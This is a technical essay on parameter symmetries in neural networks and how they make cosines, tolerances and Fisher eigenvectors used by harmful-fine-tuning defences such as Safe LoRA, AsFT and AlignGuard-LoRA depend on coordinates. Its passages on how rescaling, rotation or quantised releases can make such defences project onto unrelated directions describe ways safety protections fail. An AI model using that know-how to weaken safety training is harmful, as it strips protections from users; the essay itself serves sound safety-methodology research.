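Researchers studying generalisation faced the same problem years before anyone measured safety directions. A popular hypothesis held that a network performs well on new data when training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss changes little as the weights move. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to show that common measures of flatness alone can't explain this performance.

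They multiplied one layer by α and divided the next by α. The function stays the same, but the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss, changes by factors of up to α² or 1/α². For example, suppose the small network's loss is ½[(p − 1)² + (q − 1)²]. At the original weights, the curvature associated with p is w₁² + w₂² = 2. Rescaling by 3 raises it to 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1.

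Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima with arbitrarily large maximum curvature. In deeper networks, most of the non-zero curvatures can often be made large together. The connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant has infinite volume for every minimum of the kind they studied, so this volume cannot be used to rank them.

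A third measure is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. They made it unreliable by shrinking the first layer until a step of that distance could set the layer's weights to zero, which leaves a network with constant output. They found no such construction for a version restricted to random subspaces in plain ReLU networks, but that version is also unreliable under weight normalisation. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes part of the degeneracy in the loss surface to the representation rather than the function.

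*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) later introduced an invariant measure that multiplies a layer's curvature by its squared length. Scaling the layer by λ divides the curvature by λ² and multiplies the squared length by λ², so the product stays fixed. Across small image classifiers trained with four kinds of initialisation and four batch sizes, one version of the measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation error. Rescaling the layers by random factors between 5 and 25 left the measure unchanged, while the plain Hessian measures retained only a very weak correlation with the error.

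That repair covered one symmetry at a time. Petzka and colleagues needed a separate measure, w_jᵀHw_j for the weights w_j of unit j, to handle rescaling of single units. Kristiadi and colleagues handled changes of coordinates by multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of the metric. The eigenvalues of the product are invariant if the analyst also converts the metric to the new coordinates. Neither approach covers the invertible matrices inside an attention head.

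da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, took on that case. An earlier measure, adaptive sharpness, scales each allowed perturbation by the size of the weight it changes, and it had shown no consistent relation to generalisation in transformers. da Silva and colleagues suspected that attention symmetries were hiding the relation. Their geodesic sharpness treats all weight settings related by such a symmetry as one point. It ignores movement along the symmetry, measures lengths with a metric that the symmetry preserves, and follows the shortest paths under that metric, which may be curved.

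For simple networks whose weights occur in pairs, one of the two metrics divides each product of changes in a weight by the square of that weight. Under this metric, the inner product of a and h in the small network is 1 − 1 = 0 before the rescaling and (3 × 3)/9 − 1 = 0 after it.

They compared sharpness with the generalisation gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models identically and −1 when the rankings are opposite. For the simple networks, the gap equals the test loss.

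| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 image transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened the relation between sharpness and generalisation in all three settings. For BERT, it rose from indistinguishable from zero to about two or three standard errors above zero, if the 35 models count as independent. Flatter BERT models generalised better, as the old hypothesis predicts, but among the image models and the simple networks, the sharper ones did. Da Silva and colleagues have no explanation for this difference and say that it limits the measure's use for prediction. Accounting for the symmetries also did not single out one metric, since both metrics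 they used respect the symmetry.

Dinh and colleagues accepted that the minima that generalised well had tended to be flatter in practice, but their proofs show that raw flatness can't be the cause. Similarly, a cosine between alignment and harm could be a real regularity of how developers train models, even though it has a different value in some equivalent models.

### AsFT's cosines and tolerances

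In the AAAI version of AsFT, the average cosine between the harmful and alignment directions stays between 5.67 and 7.28 × 10⁻⁴ as the number of harmful examples rises from 10 to 500. Every run used the same released coordinates for Llama-2, so these results don't show whether the cosine would change under a symmetry. It would probably stay small under a change of coordinates chosen without looking at the updates, unless large cosines of opposite sign in different layers are canceling in the average. Publishing the cosine for each layer would show whether they are.

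The claim that harmful directions are more orthogonal than random ones is much weaker. Reparametrizing the model changes the harmful cosine but not the chance level, provided the random vectors vary equally in all coordinates. If the two updates are otherwise unrelated, stretching one well-chosen direction in each value head by a factor of eight would raise the harmful cosine above Yang and colleagues' baseline of 8.49 × 10⁻³. The harmful directions would then be less orthogonal than random ones, even though every model would behave exactly as before.

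The tolerated steps also depend on how the weights are parametrized, so rescaling individual hidden units could raise or lower the 13-fold ratio that Yang and colleagues found for Llama-2. They could avoid this problem by reporting t, the multiple of the actual weight difference that the model tolerates. A statement such as "safety fails after 20% of the harmful update" would hold under every joint linear rewriting and be easier to interpret, although it would depend on how long the harmful training ran.

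### Ponkshe and colleagues' overlaps

If Ponkshe and colleagues' code matches their formulas, their subspaces lie on the output side under the usual storage convention. According to the table above, that side is protected for the attention output and MLP down matrices, and exposed for the query, key, value and MLP up matrices. If the code matches their text instead, the pattern reverses for all of these matrices.

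On an exposed side, a symmetry can produce almost any overlap between updates. If it scales up one hidden unit of an MLP up matrix far enough, that unit's row dominates every update that touches it. The alignment, harmful and mathematical updates then all have that unit's axis as their leading output direction, and their overlaps approach 1. The energy-kept ratio also approaches 1, even for a one-dimensional subspace, while a random subspace still captures only the share expected by chance.

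Their failure to find a distinct safety subspace therefore applies only to the released coordinates, and other coordinates might reveal one. It still counts against defences that compute their subspaces from the same released weights. The MLP gate matrices offer an easy check, because no known symmetry can stretch either side of them once the gains are folded in. If alignment and harmful updates are not the closest pair in these matrices either, rescaling cannot be the reason.

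## Do models in practice differ by such transformations?

The rescaling examples show that an angle can change, but whether it does in practice depends on where the checkpoints came from. A base model, its aligned version and a harmful fine-tune of that version are each trained from the one before, and training does not normally permute or rescale the hidden units. This is the best argument for the Euclidean measurements used in Safe LoRA, AsFT and the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues. It does not hold for models trained separately, and it is weaker when someone trains with LoRA or converts a checkpoint to another format.

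### Checkpoints from one base

Networks trained independently from scratch end up with similar hidden units in different positions. This is because the usual random initialisations favour no ordering of the units and gradient-based training treats all orderings alike, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*.

Fine-tuning starts from weights in which every unit already has a role. Swapping two units would move the weights much further than a typical fine-tuning run does.

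Experiments on straight paths between models support this. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, review earlier findings that the loss often stays low along the straight line between two models trained from the same pretrained weights. Averaging two networks whose units are ordered differently usually produces a network that performs badly, so a low loss along the line suggests that the two models use the same coordinates. Zhao and colleagues note that the loss does not always stay low outside computer vision, and that language models without such a connection have been found to generalise by different strategies.

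### Gradients and orbits

A model could still slide gradually along a continuous symmetry, such as a rescaling. The weight settings that a model can reach through its symmetries form its orbit. The gradient of the loss is always at right angles to the orbit, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Let θ(t) be a smooth path along the orbit with θ(0) = θ. Every model on the path has the same outputs, so L(θ(t)) is constant.
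2. Differentiating at t = 0 gives ∇L(θ)·θ′(0) = 0.

A symmetry preserves the outputs for every input, so the result holds for each batch of training data, and therefore also when batches are sampled randomly. It also holds for any loss that depends only on the outputs, whether the training examples are safe or harmful.

In *Directions That Don't Drift*, Guerrero (2026) measured the gradient of a small attention model without rotary encoding, where rotating the queries and keys together is a symmetry. The fraction of the gradient along that symmetry was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 when random matrices replaced the gradient. Rotating the queries alone is not a symmetry, and in an image model the components for separate rotations of queries and keys made up about 24% of the gradient. A method that deleted those components as redundant would therefore discard learning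 signal.

### What gradient flow conserves

The same fact produces quantities that stay constant during training. Take the part of the small network that computes p = w₁w₂, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to p. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weights at the rates

dw₁/dt = −g w₂ and dw₂/dt = −g w₁.

Both w₁² and w₂² then change at the rate −2g w₁w₂, so the balance w₁² − w₂² stays constant. It is 0 at (1, 1) and about 8.9 at (3, 1/3), so gradient flow cannot move the network from one setting to the other, although both compute the same function.

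In a gated MLP, each hidden unit has a constant of this kind: the squared length of its row in W_up minus the squared length of its column in W_down. For an attention head with its own value matrix, the constant is itself a matrix,

W_V W_Vᵀ − W_Oᵀ W_O.

To derive it, take a small change of value coordinates, T = I + εX. This moves the two weight matrices in the direction (XW_V, −W_O X). Their gradients, G_V and G_O, are together orthogonal to this direction for every X, so G_V W_Vᵀ = W_Oᵀ G_O. Gradient flow changes W_V W_Vᵀ by the left side plus its transpose, and W_Oᵀ W_O by the right side plus its transpose, so W_V W_Vᵀ − W_Oᵀ W_O stays fixed. Any pure stretch of the value space would change this difference, so gradient flow cannot turn a head into a stretched copy of itself.

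These results protect a comparison against drift between checkpoints, but not against the same transformation applied to all of them, because a network that starts at (3, 1/3) also has a gradient orthogonal to its orbit and keeps its own balance.

### Large steps, weight decay and Adam

Real training takes finite steps. If one step of gradient descent has learning rate η, the new balance is

(w₁² − w₂²)(1 − η²g²).

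The error grows with the square of the step. With ηg = 0.01, an imbalance shrinks by 0.01% per step, so ordinary gradient descent with small steps nearly conserves the balance.

Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, is not invariant under rescaling, because the sum of squared weights differs between (1, 1) and (3, 1/3). With decay of strength λ, gradient flow shrinks the imbalance at the rate 2λ. Fine-tuning is usually too short for this to matter much. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.1, decay shrinks the weights by at most 0.2% over 2,000 steps. Pretraining runs for much longer at higher learning rates, so decay can strongly affect the balance of the released model.

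Adam has a more direct effect because it rescales each weight's update separately, which makes the first step about the same size for every weight. At (3, 1/3), the orbit runs in the direction (3, −1/3) and an Adam step that raises p is proportional to (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.62. At (1, 1), where the weights are balanced, the orbit runs in the direction (1, −1) and the cosine is zero. Adam therefore drifts along the orbit when a pair of weights is unbalanced, even if its steps are tiny.

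Symmetries account for about 0.38% of the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, so if Adam's rescaling left an update with no particular relation to the orbits, about 0.38% of its squared length would lie along them. Such drift would hardly change the length of a weight difference. But if two updates drifted in the same way, the drift alone could add as much as 0.0038 to their cosine, six times the average of 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ that Yang and colleagues found between harmful and alignment directions. The common starting point therefore justifies statements such as "these updates are far from parallel", but not interpretations of the third or fourth decimal place of the cosine.

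### The coordinates in which training happens

A stronger form of the defence is that the released coordinates are not arbitrary if the aim is to predict training. Harmful fine-tuning happens when somebody downloads particular weights and runs an optimizer on them, and the same model written in different coordinates would train differently.

In the small network, a gradient step from (1, 1) that raises p changes w₁ and w₂ equally. From the equivalent point (3, 1/3), the step is proportional to (1/3, 3). Translating this step back into the original coordinates gives (1/9, 9), which has a cosine of 0.72 with the first step. Two users who ran the same training on these equivalent networks would therefore get different models and different weight differences.

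Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove that if the whole parameter space is rotated, stochastic gradient descent follows the same path, rotated. Adam does not, because it treats each coordinate separately. To measure how rotation affects Adam, they rotated each gradient, let Adam compute its step in the rotated space, and rotated the step back before applying it to the model.

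When the whole parameter space was randomly rotated, Adam trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model 16% more slowly and a small image transformer 96% more slowly. Separate rotations within each layer slowed training less. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same output unit did not slow training, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. Training also improved when Maes and colleagues chose the rotations from the singular vectors of the gradients, so the standard axes are good for Adam but not the best available.

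Guerrero found the same dependence in a simpler test, running each optimizer on a problem and on a rotated copy of it. After 15 steps, the two Adam runs differed by as much as 1.8 in a single weight, which is about the size of the weights. For a version of gradient descent, the difference was about 10⁻¹⁵.

These experiments partly support the defence. A rotation preserves every Euclidean length and angle, but it changed how fast the models learned, so Adam depends on the individual axes. An analyst can therefore cite training as a reason to use the released axes, but this doesn't yet justify using the ordinary dot product.

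Theory also supports this. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on results that link AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, to a limit on the largest single entry of a weight matrix, and Muon, a newer optimizer, to a limit on the largest singular value. In the paper's GPT-2 experiments, AdamW produced matrices with a few outlying singular values, while Muon produced a more concentrated spectrum. A subspace built from leading singular vectors may therefore depend partly on which optimizer the developer chose.

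### Special axes in the residual stream

Training selects particular coordinates in the residual stream. If the normalisation gains are folded in, any rotation of the stream leaves a Llama-style model's outputs unchanged, so the function alone doesn't single out any axis. Yet in trained transformers, activations are far larger on a few axes than on the others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews the evidence on these outlier dimensions, including the finding that removing them clearly hurts performance, and the hypothesis that the choice of optimizer causes them.

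Later experiments support that hypothesis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before it computes Adam's running averages. Models trained this way had almost no outlier activations. *S2D* (2026) collects related results using excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavier tails. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 in models trained with Adam and stayed much lower in models trained with stochastic gradient descent.

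Adam's rescaling may also shape the path the weights take during training. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), a single direction accounted for about 68% of the variation in the weights' drift with the rescaling and 52% without it. But the model without the rescaling drifted about 2,000 times as far and lost all its accuracy on the test task, so the difference partly reflects failed training.

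These findings mean that a regularity tied to the coordinates of the released weights can be real and repeatable and still come from the optimizer. They don't show that the special axes are safety axes.

### Rotated and rescaled releases

Outlier axes make quantization less accurate because one very large value forces a coarse rounding grid on all the others. Rotation spreads the large value across many entries. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 100 and the rest close to 1 in size. After a random rotation, the largest entry is typically about 7. QuaRot therefore rotates the residual stream before rounding, and other tools rescale units for similar reasons. Apart from the rounding, the converted model computes the same function as the published one.

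An alignment direction saved from the original model needs the same conversion as the adapter in Sweeney's experiment. If the tool replaces a matrix W with QW, the alignment direction D for that matrix must become QD. For a random rotation Q in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between D and QD is usually below 0.02 in absolute value, so with an unconverted D, Safe LoRA would project the user's updates onto an effectively unrelated direction.

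Someone who wants to subtract one version from the other should reverse the conversion first.

Rounding is harder to undo. Four bits allow 16 levels, and for weights that follow a bell curve, the best evenly spaced 16-level grid leaves an error of about 11% of the matrix's length. If fine-tuning changed the matrix by 1%, the rounding error would be about eleven times as long as the update, so an alignment direction computed from a 4-bit checkpoint would be mostly noise, even in the right coordinates.

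### LoRA as a change of coordinates

LoRA trains in coordinates of its own, because the optimizer adjusts the factors B and A and not the matrix W₀ + sBA itself, where s is a fixed scale. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for W. One small step of gradient descent on B and A changes the matrix by approximately

−ηs²(GAᵀA + BBᵀG),

while full fine-tuning would change it by −ηG. LoRA thus filters the gradient through the current values of its own factors. B starts at zero and A starts with random entries, so at rank 8 the first step can only use the eight input directions that the rows of A happen to span.

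The filter also depends on how the product is factored. Doubling B and halving A divides the first term by four and multiplies the second by four, so the next training step is different.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of this difference in finished models. They computed the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. A singular vector of the new matrix counts as an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the old matrix falls below a threshold. A vector can meet this condition even though the old singular vectors span the whole space, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the closest of them.

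The study examined the ten leading singular vectors of each matrix in Llama-2 7B models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, and in RoBERTa, a smaller language model, fine-tuned on six classification tasks. LoRA produced intruder dimensions in Llama-2 at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. A LoRA run at rank 2,048 on mathematics looked like full fine-tuning, so low rank appears to be part of the cause. Four LoRA variants showed the same pattern, and changing the random seed did not change it.

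Intruder dimensions also affect behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of these dimensions after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict the pretraining text and lost little accuracy on the new task. This is better evidence than the angles, because it links a feature of the weights to a change in the outputs.

For safety research, the training method is therefore a possible confounder. Meta produced the alignment direction of Llama-2 by training the full model, whereas many harmful updates come from LoRA. An unusual angle between the two could come entirely from this difference in method, not from the difference between safe and harmful data. Comparing harmful and harmless LoRA updates of the same rank would control for this. The confounder matters particularly for AsFT, because its angles and its penalty mostly involve different kinds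 of update.

### What transfer between separately trained models recovers

Models with different pretraining lack the shared starting point, so the cosine between, say, their alignment directions is meaningless. Transfer experiments show how serious the mismatch is by adding a weight difference from a source model to a target model with different pretraining and measuring whether the target gains the skill.

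TransFusion, the re-basin method of Rinaldi and colleagues, uses only exact symmetries and no data. It first pairs the attention heads of the two models by comparing their singular values, which do not depend on the order of units within a head. It then reorders the units inside each pair. Stretching the value space would change those singular values, so the method can fail to pair two heads that do the same thing at different scales.

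The earlier result on house numbers came from applying this method to two versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Matching also turned losses into gains on other tasks. On satellite images, a 7.6-point loss became a 5.0-point gain, and on traffic signs, a 5.4-point loss became a 1.1-point gain. On judging whether two questions mean the same thing, an 8.3-point loss became a 6.5-point gain.

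Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, allowed rotations as well as reorderings. For each layer they learned an orthogonal matrix U and added UᵀΔWU to the target, where ΔW is the source's weight difference. They learned U from 100 labelled images for each of eight datasets, with ten altered copies of each image. The target model averaged 51.8% accuracy alone, 51.5% with the weight difference added directly, and 71.9% with the rotated version added.

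Fine-tuning the target on the same few images, without any source model, gave 72.9%. The matrix U has hundreds of thousands of free angles per layer, enough to fit much of the task without information from the source model. Kawamoto and colleagues did not try rotating a random matrix of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the source model. The form UᵀΔWU is also not a general symmetry of attention, because the two sides of a query, key or value matrix connect to different spaces.

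*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, GradFix, which avoids matching units. GradFix computes the target model's gradient on a few labelled examples and keeps only those entries of the source's weight difference whose sign would reduce the target's loss. With one image per class, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 54.5% to 64.5%. Choosing signs at random left it at 54.5%. Brief fine-tuning on the same images gave about 60%, so part of the gain came from the source model.

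The source's weight difference probably did not contribute a direction. In one variant, Rinaldi and colleagues kept only the size of each change from the source and took all the signs, and therefore the direction, from the target's gradient. Accuracy was 64.2%, almost the same as before. When they took the signs from a full fine-tuning run of the target instead, accuracy reached 92.9%, close to the 94.7% of that run itself.

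BiCo, the most successful of the four methods, comes from Son, Jung and colleagues' *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026). Like Ruscio and Thompson's analysis, it relies on the fact that input activations and output gradients together shape each update. It therefore computes two orthogonal matrices per layer, one to match the models' input activations and one to match their output gradients. Both have a closed formula, so the method needs no training.

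Before matching, the cosines between the two models' activations were extremely low, but their centred kernel alignment was high. This score measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one model correspond to those in the other, and it does not change when one model's activations are rotated. After matching, the cosines rose substantially. The two models therefore represented similar relationships between inputs in different coordinates.

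Son and colleagues compared the methods on one pair of CLIP models and eight image datasets. The comparison includes THESEUS, which matches activations on both sides of a layer.

| Method | Labelled images per class | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | none | 62.2 |
| Weight difference added directly | none | 54.2 |
| TransFusion (reordering) | none | 63.7 |
| THESEUS (activations) | 5 | 68.9 |
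| GradFix (gradient signs) | 5 | 70.8 |
| BiCo (activations and gradients) | 5 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning the target | full dataset | 92.9 |

Reordering recovered about 5% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and BiCo recovered 58%. In a separate test with 100 calibration images, matching both inputs and outputs gave 79.7%, matching only outputs gave 70.5%, and matching only inputs gave 61.2%, which was below the unmodified target. The method also worked between language models of different sizes. When Son and colleagues transferred weight differences from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and trained a simple classifier on 50 examples, average accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.0%.

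If two separately trained models differed only by a symmetry, the right transformation would transfer the whole skill. None of these methods came close to that without using signs taken from the target's own fine-tuning. Better matching might transfer more of the skill, but models with different pretraining also compute different functions, and no change of coordinates can remove that difference.

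All four studies transferred skills in classifying images or text. None transferred an alignment direction or measured refusals, so they don't show whether a safety direction from one model would make a separately trained model safer. A classification score would be a poor substitute for a safety test. Even a rise in refusals could occur because the transferred direction damaged the model or made it refuse harmless requests as well.

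## What do the Fisher metric and other invariant metrics repair?

Rescaling the small network changed the Euclidean cosine between a and h from 0 to 0.8 without changing the function any checkpoint computes. The Euclidean metric depends only on how the weights are written, so one repair is to measure each weight change by its effect on the model's outputs. The Fisher matrix does this for small changes. Angles measured with it are invariant, but its eigenvectors, which several safety studies rely on, still depend on the coordinates.

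### Deriving the Fisher matrix

Let P(y|x; θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to output y after prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a weight change δ moves these probabilities. It is the average log-ratio between the old and new probabilities, over outputs drawn from the old model:

KL = E[log P(y|x; θ) − log P(y|x; θ + δ)].

Write s for the gradient of log P with respect to the weights, and H for its matrix of second derivatives. For small δ, the divergence is approximately

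KL ≈ −E[s]·δ − ½ δᵀE[H]δ.

Two steps simplify this:

1. The linear term is zero. Since s = ∇P/P, averaging over outputs gives the sum of ∇P over all outputs. The probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero.
2. The second derivative is H = ∇²P/P − ssᵀ. The part ∇²P/P averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves −E[H] = E[ssᵀ].

The result is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = E[ssᵀ].

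*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines the Fisher matrix F as the covariance of this gradient over cases sampled from the model's own distribution. The Fisher inner product of two weight changes δ₁ and δ₂ is δ₁ᵀFδ₂, and their Fisher cosine is this inner product divided by the product of their Fisher lengths, √(δ₁ᵀFδ₁) and √(δ₂ᵀFδ₂).

For Llama-2 7B, F would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ entries, but an analyst can compute a cosine without building the matrix. As the weights start to move along δ, each token's score changes at some rate. The product s·δ for a token is its rate minus the mean rate under the model's probabilities. At each position in the text, the Fisher inner product of two weight changes is therefore the covariance between their lists of rates under those probabilities. The analyst then averages this covariance over positions.

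### Why the inner product is invariant

Suppose θ′ = Mθ describes the same model as θ, where M is an invertible matrix. A weight change δ becomes Mδ. By the chain rule, the gradient s becomes M⁻ᵀs, so the Fisher matrix becomes

F′ = M⁻ᵀFM⁻¹.

The inner product of the two transformed changes is then

(Mδ₁)ᵀF′(Mδ₂) = δ₁ᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀFM⁻¹Mδ₂ = δ₁ᵀFδ₂.

The same proof covers linear symmetries, where θ and θ′ lie in the same parameter space, and linear reparametrizations, where they lie in different spaces. For a nonlinear reparametrization, M is the Jacobian at the current point, and the result is again exact only for infinitesimal changes.

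Kristiadi and colleagues recommend replacing a metric G with M⁻ᵀGM⁻¹. This conversion repairs any metric, including the Euclidean one, in the same way. In the small network, M multiplies w₁ by 3 and divides w₂ by 3, so the converted Euclidean metric divides products of changes in w₁ by 9 and multiplies products of changes in w₂ by 9. The inner product of (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0) is then 9/9 − 1 = 0, as it was before the rescaling.

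This conversion requires a record of the original coordinates. Someone who downloads the network at (3, 1/3, 1, 1) without its history has no reason to treat (1, 1, 1, 1) as the original. Recomputing the Fisher matrix on the rewritten model gives M⁻ᵀFM⁻¹ without that record.

Forgetting the conversion can cause measurable errors. Kristiadi and colleagues computed the Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models, for one trained network. The score was −212.7 with ordinary weights and −227.1 with the same network stored using weight normalisation, although the data-fit term was −143.4 both times.

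Kristiadi and colleagues describe a family of matrices, built from the derivatives of a network's outputs, that convert automatically just as the Fisher matrix does. They argue that invariance should not decide the choice of metric. The better reason to choose the Fisher matrix is that its lengths measure how much a weight change moves the model's output distribution. A squared Fisher length of 0.02, for example, corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.01. The change in behaviour can't be calculated from Euclidean length alone.

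### The rescaling example with Gaussian outputs

To calculate a Fisher matrix for the small network, we have to turn its two outputs into probability distributions. Let each output follow a bell curve with variance one, centred on p·x₁ for the first output and q·x₂ for the second. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres. If m₁ and m₂ are the mean squares of x₁ and x₂ over the prompts, a small weight change that alters p by dp and q by dq has squared Fisher length

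m₁dp² + m₂dq².

The change a raises both p and q by 1, while h raises p by 1 and lowers q by 1. Their Fisher cosine is therefore

(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

Rescaling doesn't affect this formula, since p and q stay the same. The cosine still depends on the choice of prompts: it is 0 when m₁ = m₂, but 0.6 when x₁ has mean square 4 and x₂ has mean square 1.

The Fisher cosine between an alignment direction and a harmful direction likewise depends on the set of prompts used to compute it. The same two directions could be nearly parallel on harmful requests and nearly orthogonal on requests for recipes. Both values would be correct, so a study that reports a Fisher cosine without describing its prompts has not fully defined what it measured.

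Fisher length doesn't measure safety, even on harmful requests, because it counts a switch from one polite refusal to another the same as a switch from refusal to compliance. It also depends on how confident the model already is. Suppose a model chooses between a refusing token, with probability r, and a complying one, and each unit step along a weight direction lowers the refusing token's score by 1. The squared Fisher length of a unit step is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at r = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at r = 0.99. A direction that would eventually break a confident refusal can therefore have a very small Fisher length at the current weights, and detecting it may require comparing outputs after a large weight change.

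### Why Fisher eigenvectors are not invariant

An eigenvector of F is a direction v that satisfies Fv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is

λ = vᵀFv / vᵀv.

The numerator is the squared Fisher length of v, and the denominator is its squared Euclidean length. An eigenvalue therefore compares two metrics, and only the Fisher metric converts automatically when the weights are reparametrized. The table shows the effect of the rescaling on the small network, with m₁ = m₂ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

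| Quantity | Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | Weights (3, 1/3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean cosine of a and h | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fisher cosine of a and h | 0 | 0 |
| Fisher cosine of a and h, with m₁ = 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rank of the Fisher matrix | 2 | 2 |
| Largest Fisher eigenvalue | 2 | 9.11 |
| Sum of the eigenvalues (the trace) | 4 | 11.11 |
| Share of the trace in the largest eigenvalue | 0.5 | 0.82 |

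The largest eigenvalue, a common measure of sharpness, rises exactly as the curvature of the loss did in the flat-minima example. A large enough rescaling factor would bring this eigenvalue's share of the trace as close to 1 as we like. The rank stays the same because M is invertible. The null space, which contains every direction of zero Fisher length, transforms with the weights.

Rescaling can also change which output the leading eigenvector controls. Suppose that on harmful prompts x₁ has mean square 1 and x₂ has mean square 4. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the direction that changes q has eigenvalue 8, and the direction that changes p has eigenvalue 2. At (3, 1/3, 1, 1), the eigenvalue for q is still 8, but the eigenvalue for p is 9.11, so the leading eigenvector changes p instead. A defence that froze the leading direction would protect q in the first version of the network and p in the second.

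This weakens claims about how concentrated safety is in the Fisher spectrum. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) reports that the top 32 eigenvectors hold over 85% of the Fisher energy in most blocks of its model. The eigenvectors were also stable across separate batches of data, with an average cosine similarity above 0.95 in the middle and later layers. This stability rules out sampling noise as the explanation, but it doesn't show that another equivalent set of weights would have the same spectrum. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also use Fisher eigenvectors to define the directions that matter for safety.

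Reordering units and rotating the residual stream preserve the eigenvalues because both are isometries. The released coordinates also affect how gradient training proceeds, so an eigenvector in those coordinates can still help predict training.

### Directions of zero length, and damping

Moving along a symmetry orbit doesn't change the outputs, so the movement has zero Fisher length. The Fisher matrix is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse. According to *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, the symmetry directions make up the whole null space at what it calls regular points. At other points the null space is larger, for example when a hidden unit is inactive or two units compute the same feature.

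LoRA training starts at a point of this second kind, because B is zero there and changing A has no effect. For a rank-8 update to a matrix with 4,096 inputs, all 32,768 entries of A can change without effect, and the symmetry of the factors accounts for only 64 of those dimensions.

Computing the Fisher metric on a finite set of prompts enlarges its null space much further. In Llama-2 7B, the weights before the unembedding affect the token scores only through the final vector of 4,096 entries. Each position in the text therefore adds at most 4,096 to the rank of the Fisher matrix for those weights. A thousand harmful prompts with 100 answer tokens each give a rank of at most 410 million, out of 6.6 billion weights. At least about 94% of the dimensions have zero Fisher length on those prompts, whereas symmetries account for only about 0.38% of the model's dimensions. Most of these extra directions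 could change the model's answers to other prompts.

Some calculations need the inverse of F, such as the natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient of the loss by F⁻¹. The usual solution is damping, which replaces F with F + εI for a small ε. The added term is a multiple of the Euclidean metric, so it brings back the original problem. In the small network with m₁ = m₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the damped cosine of a and h is 0 before the rescaling and 0.8/3, or 0.27, after it.

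Wang and Wang handle the zero-length directions differently. When several weight changes have the same first-order effect on the outputs, they choose the one perpendicular to the orbit in the Euclidean metric. The others differ from it only by movement along the orbit, so the choice affects the weights but not the model's immediate behaviour. However, they find that a series of these steps can return the model to its original function but leave it with different weights.

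Computing the Fisher cosine between two weight changes doesn't require inverting the Fisher matrix, so it requires no damping. The cosine is undefined only when either change has zero Fisher length, and is unreliable when either length is close to zero.

### The true and the empirical Fisher matrix

The derivation draws the outputs y from the model. Many programs instead use the answers in a dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* finds this matrix considerably less useful as a measure of curvature, although it largely preserves invariance under reparametrization. The proof above also works for the empirical matrix, because the gradient s becomes M⁻ᵀs for any fixed answer.

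Lengths measured with the empirical Fisher matrix have a different meaning from lengths measured with the true one. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical matrix does not generally capture second-order information, and argue that the conditions under which it approaches the true one are unlikely to hold in practice. In the small network, the output distribution is a bell curve with variance one, so the gradient is proportional to the error, the difference between the dataset's answer and the model's prediction. If the network fits its data perfectly, every error is zero and so is the empirical matrix, even though the outputs are still sensitive to the weights.

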